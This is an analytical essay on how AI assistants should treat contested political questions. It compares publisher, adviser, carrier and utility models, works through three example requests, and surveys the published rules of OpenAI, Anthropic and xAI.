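Wu worried that businesses would use the First Amendment opportunistically to escape ordinary regulation. Truth on the Market's *Constitutional Dynamism* (2013) replied that American courts uphold almost every economic regulation, so a business with a real grievance often has no other constitutional argument. Its example was the owner of a talking cat who challenged a business licence requirement on free-speech grounds. This lack of alternatives explains why companies call their products speech, but it doesn't help a court decide when they are right.

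### Sorting by use and by layer

The EU's AI Act already regulates AI partly by use. It imposes demanding duties on systems for tasks such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. For an ordinary chatbot, the main requirement is that users be told they are dealing with a machine. Separate rules apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, whatever its customers build with it. The therapy laws in Utah and Illinois also depend on how AI is used.

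Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into layers, which allows a different comparison for each one. A data centre that rents computing power to rival developers looks like a utility, and a finished app with a faulty age check looks like a product. Most of the choices that developers call editorial are about the model, which sits between the data centre and the app. The layers aren't perfectly separate, however, because a developer can produce the same slant by training the model or by adding a line to the app's system prompt.

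With layers, a developer could also keep its model neutral and let other businesses build partisan products on it, much as one printing firm can print both a conservative newspaper and a socialist one. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) comes close to this. It lets a business instruct the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. But in ChatGPT itself, where people expect objectivity, outside businesses may not introduce biases that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

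OpenAI acknowledges that someone using the business's product may not know about the instruction. Newspaper readers can tell what to expect from the name at the top of the paper, and users of a partisan assistant ought to get a similar warning.

### Which jobs are common

The most detailed public figures on what people do with an assistant come from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and American universities. They used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up 29 per cent of messages, and seeking information and writing made up 24 per cent each.

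Practical guidance includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, so the adviser comparison fits best here, though simple requests such as a gym routine don't require a fiduciary. Seeking information is closest to reading a newspaper or an encyclopedia. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. The carrier's duty of equal treatment makes most sense for that work. Programming accounted for about 4 per cent of messages, although business customers use models for it far more.

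So the publisher comparison, which dominates the American legal argument, naturally fits perhaps a quarter of what people did with ChatGPT. Contested policy questions are presumably a small fraction of that quarter, though the study had no separate category for politics. But users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, so if one in a hundred concerned a political dispute, that would still be 25 million a day.

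How often people ask for something is also a poor measure of how much it matters. Health, fitness and self-care made up about 6 per cent of messages, but one bad answer about insulin could do more harm than many badly written emails.

### Three requests

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "Which side is right on rent control?" A publisher with a declared editorial line would choose a side and argue for it. Readers of a libertarian magazine would expect to read that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and they could discount the claim if they liked. But the comparison offers little guidance to an AI developer without an editorial line, and most large AI developers deny having one.

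A professional would first identify what evidence can settle. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019) found that San Francisco's 1994 expansion of rent control helped tenants stay in their homes, but also that landlords of the affected buildings cut the supply of rental housing by 15 per cent, which probably raised rents across the city. An economist could report both findings and add that people may reasonably disagree about whether the benefit to existing tenants is worth the cost to later ones. But a professional works towards a client's goal, and this user has given no goal except to know the answer.

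The carrier comparison suggests that an assistant should make an equally good case for each side, though it can be hard to decide how many sides there are. An assistant treated as a utility would have to answer a user at the same price and speed whatever her politics, but its duties as a utility wouldn't determine what the answer contained.

The second user asks, "Should I stop taking this medicine?" Nearly everyone would want the assistant to act like a professional. It should ask which medicine she takes and why she wants to stop. It should warn her that stopping some drugs suddenly, such as those for epilepsy, can be dangerous, and tell her to talk to the prescriber or a pharmacist first. The comparison with a professional is less helpful if she can't reach either of them. A doctor would then have to examine her or use their own judgment, but an assistant can't examine her and its judgment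 may not be good enough.

In its 2025 rules, OpenAI dealt with this by telling the model to give information but leave "definitive advice" to licensed professionals. If a user gets dizzy when standing up, the model should explain the usual cause and when to see a doctor, but not diagnose the user. This combines the content of a good health column with some of a doctor's caution.

A real health column could stop there and leave the reader to apply it to herself. It could also take an editorial position against overprescribing, which would be legitimate in a magazine but dangerous in a reply to someone holding a bottle of epilepsy pills. Equal service to both sides would be absurd. A carrier could usefully connect her to a pharmacist, and a utility regulator would care whether the assistant was available at 3 a.m. and worked as well in Spanish as in English. Those things may matter a great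 deal to her, but they don't determine what the assistant should say about the pills.

The publisher comparison is a poor fit for the third request, "Draft a letter opposing the new road." Newspapers don't write their readers' letters, and they may reject any they dislike, so an AI developer that followed their example could help the road's supporters and turn its opponents away. A carrier would have to serve both equally. But a carrier doesn't write letters either, so the carrier comparison doesn't settle whether the assistant should suggest arguments the user hasn't thought of, or what it should do if the user wants to write that the road will cost $80 million when the published estimate is $50 million.

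A lawyer's habits are more useful here. A lawyer would argue the client's side and omit the arguments for the road from the letter, but would warn her privately that the council will check the figure. Suppose she then asks for 200 versions to send under invented names. A telephone company would connect all 200 calls, but a decent lawyer would refuse the request because the council would think that 200 residents had written.

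### What each comparison would put in the rules

Each of these comparisons, if taken seriously, would lead a developer to write a different rule about contested policy. The rules in this table are invented and use rent control as the example.

| Comparison | Approach to contested policy | A rule the developer might write |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A declared line | "Argue that rent control harms tenants, and tell users that this is our company's position." |
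| Professional adviser | Silence about its own views | "Explain the evidence, don't volunteer an opinion, and help the user pursue her own aims." |
| Common carrier | Equal service to all sides | "Help supporters and opponents of rent control equally well." |
| Public utility | No say beyond access and reliability | "Keep the service working for everyone. We have no rule about rent control." |

The utility's approach is the hardest to carry out, because the model still has to produce some answer, and having no rule about a subject doesn't make its answers neutral. If a developer writes nothing about rent control, the answer will depend on the training data and on the people who rated sample replies, and those raters may lean one way without anyone having intended it.

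Equal service is easier to check, but for an open question someone still has to decide what "equal" means. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking the people who disagree. By this definition, the best answer is the one that the most people on each side would call fair to their view, provided that the same percentage of each side approves. If 80 per cent of rent control's supporters but only 40 per cent of its opponents approved of an answer, Stray would prefer one that 65 per cent of each side approved of.

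Using approval as the test avoids counting sentences or arguments, which was one of the problems with equal carriage. But someone still has to define the sides, and people may disapprove of an answer because it reports an accurate finding they dislike. Approval is therefore a better test of how an answer handles a clash of values than of whether it gets the facts right.

### What developers have published

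Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, its models should represent significant viewpoints "without imposing an editorial stance", which almost explicitly rejects the newspaper's approach. If asked whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should normally give context without taking a position. If a user insists that it pick a side, it should remind them that the answer doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's view. Newspapers print a similar disclaimer beside guest columns, but not beside their own editorials.

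The same document also has elements of equal service. If a user asks the model to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, it should write the argument without lecturing the user about housing shortages. By the same reasoning, it should write the letter opposing the road. OpenAI also doesn't let the model avoid politics altogether, because it regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda".

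The model's rules still involve some editing. They require it to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, and to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Few people would object to the second rule, but the first requires somebody to decide how much attention a popular view with weak evidence should get.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October 2026 version keeps objectivity as a default. Users and businesses can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because they seem to want to hear it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses about 500 prompts. One of the faults it counts is the model expressing political opinions as its own, which is a normal part of an editorial writer's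 job.

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) uses a comparison outside the usual four. It likens Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, all of whom serve people with opposing politics, and asks for "professional reticence" about hot-button issues. This is closest to the professional's silence, but it doesn't require the user asking about rent control to have a goal that an adviser could serve, because a civil servant has duties to the whole public and can explain a policy to anyone. The reticence mainly covers questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and Claude should still say when the evidence is clear.

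Anthropic also promises something like equal service, saying in an update on election safeguards that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It tests this with pairs of requests from opposing sides, as an auditor might test a carrier. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

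Developers have since replaced those models, and a company's own test deserves some caution. The test also measures only part of the problem, because a model could write equally good letters for and against the road and still lean one way when asked whether the road is a good idea. This may partly explain why Americans in the Stanford and Dartmouth survey saw most models as left-leaning, even though several of the same companies' models did well on Anthropic's test.

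xAI's published prompts for Grok are harder to place. The demand for sources from all sides sounds like equal service, but a carrier wouldn't override a customer who wanted a partisan answer, as Grok may do in favour of a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". Grok's licence to be politically incorrect isn't professional reticence either. The prompts most resemble the policy of a newspaper that distrusts the rest of the press and promises to print what its rivals won't. Such a paper has an outlook, whether or not it supports a party.

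None of these three developers tells its general-purpose assistant to support a party or a position on rent control. They could do so under the publisher comparison, but so far their published rules mostly follow the other comparisons.

### When a conversation changes role

Critics of sorting by task object that conversations don't stay within one task. A user might ask which side is right on rent control, then ask whether her landlord's 18 per cent rent increase is legal, then request a letter urging the council to cap rents. The assistant has gone from encyclopedia to legal adviser to speechwriter without either of them announcing a change.

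An assistant's words don't reveal which role it is playing. In *Speech in speech out*, Grimmelmann imagines a robot that switches on a light bulb. A light that seems purely functional can also carry a message, as two lanterns in a Boston church tower did when they signalled that the British were coming by sea. In the same way, "landlords here may raise rents by 5 per cent a year" could be a line in an article, advice to a tenant, or a claim in her letter.

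One reply is that people change roles too, and the law can treat each role differently. A doctor who writes a newspaper column owes her patients duties that she doesn't owe her readers. Courts likewise treated Christopher Lowe's newsletters and his telephone hotline differently. Wu accepts that any boundary between tools and speech products may be imperfect, but argues that courts have to draw one somewhere or the First Amendment will cover everything.

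This answer is reasonable for courts, which can read the whole conversation afterwards, but less helpful to a developer, whose model has to respond before anyone knows where the conversation is going. If the developer told the model to follow the strictest role whenever there is doubt, a student writing an essay on tenancy law would get the warnings meant for a tenant facing eviction, and the assistant would become less useful to almost everyone.

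A better approach is to decide which information may pass from one role to another. OpenAI's October 2026 revision does some of this. In an example Infobae describes, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets her correct it. In another example, which thezvi quotes, a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on federal agencies, and the model should give him both sides' views of the ruling. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives OpenAI's reason, that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. So personal details may shape advice about the user's own life but shouldn't slant an account of a public dispute.

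The blogger complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and won't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The tenant's case is harder. If she returns to the subject of rent control after describing her rent increase, a good adviser would mention that a cap might help her, but a neutral account of the policy wouldn't discuss her situation. The assistant can do both by giving her the same summary of the evidence that it would give her landlord, and then separately explaining how a cap would affect her lease.

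A declared political line is much harder to keep separate from the assistant's other work. If a developer trains its general-purpose assistant to oppose rent control, the training may also affect how the assistant reads the tenant's lease, or how hard it works on her letter to the council. She would get worse legal help because of the developer's opinion about housing policy. A newspaper doesn't have this problem, because its editorial writers don't also act as its readers' lawyers. A general-purpose developer therefore has a practical reason to keep its politics out of the model, even where no law requires it. The publisher of a single-purpose product, such as a debating app or a party's campaign assistant, faces much less of this risk.
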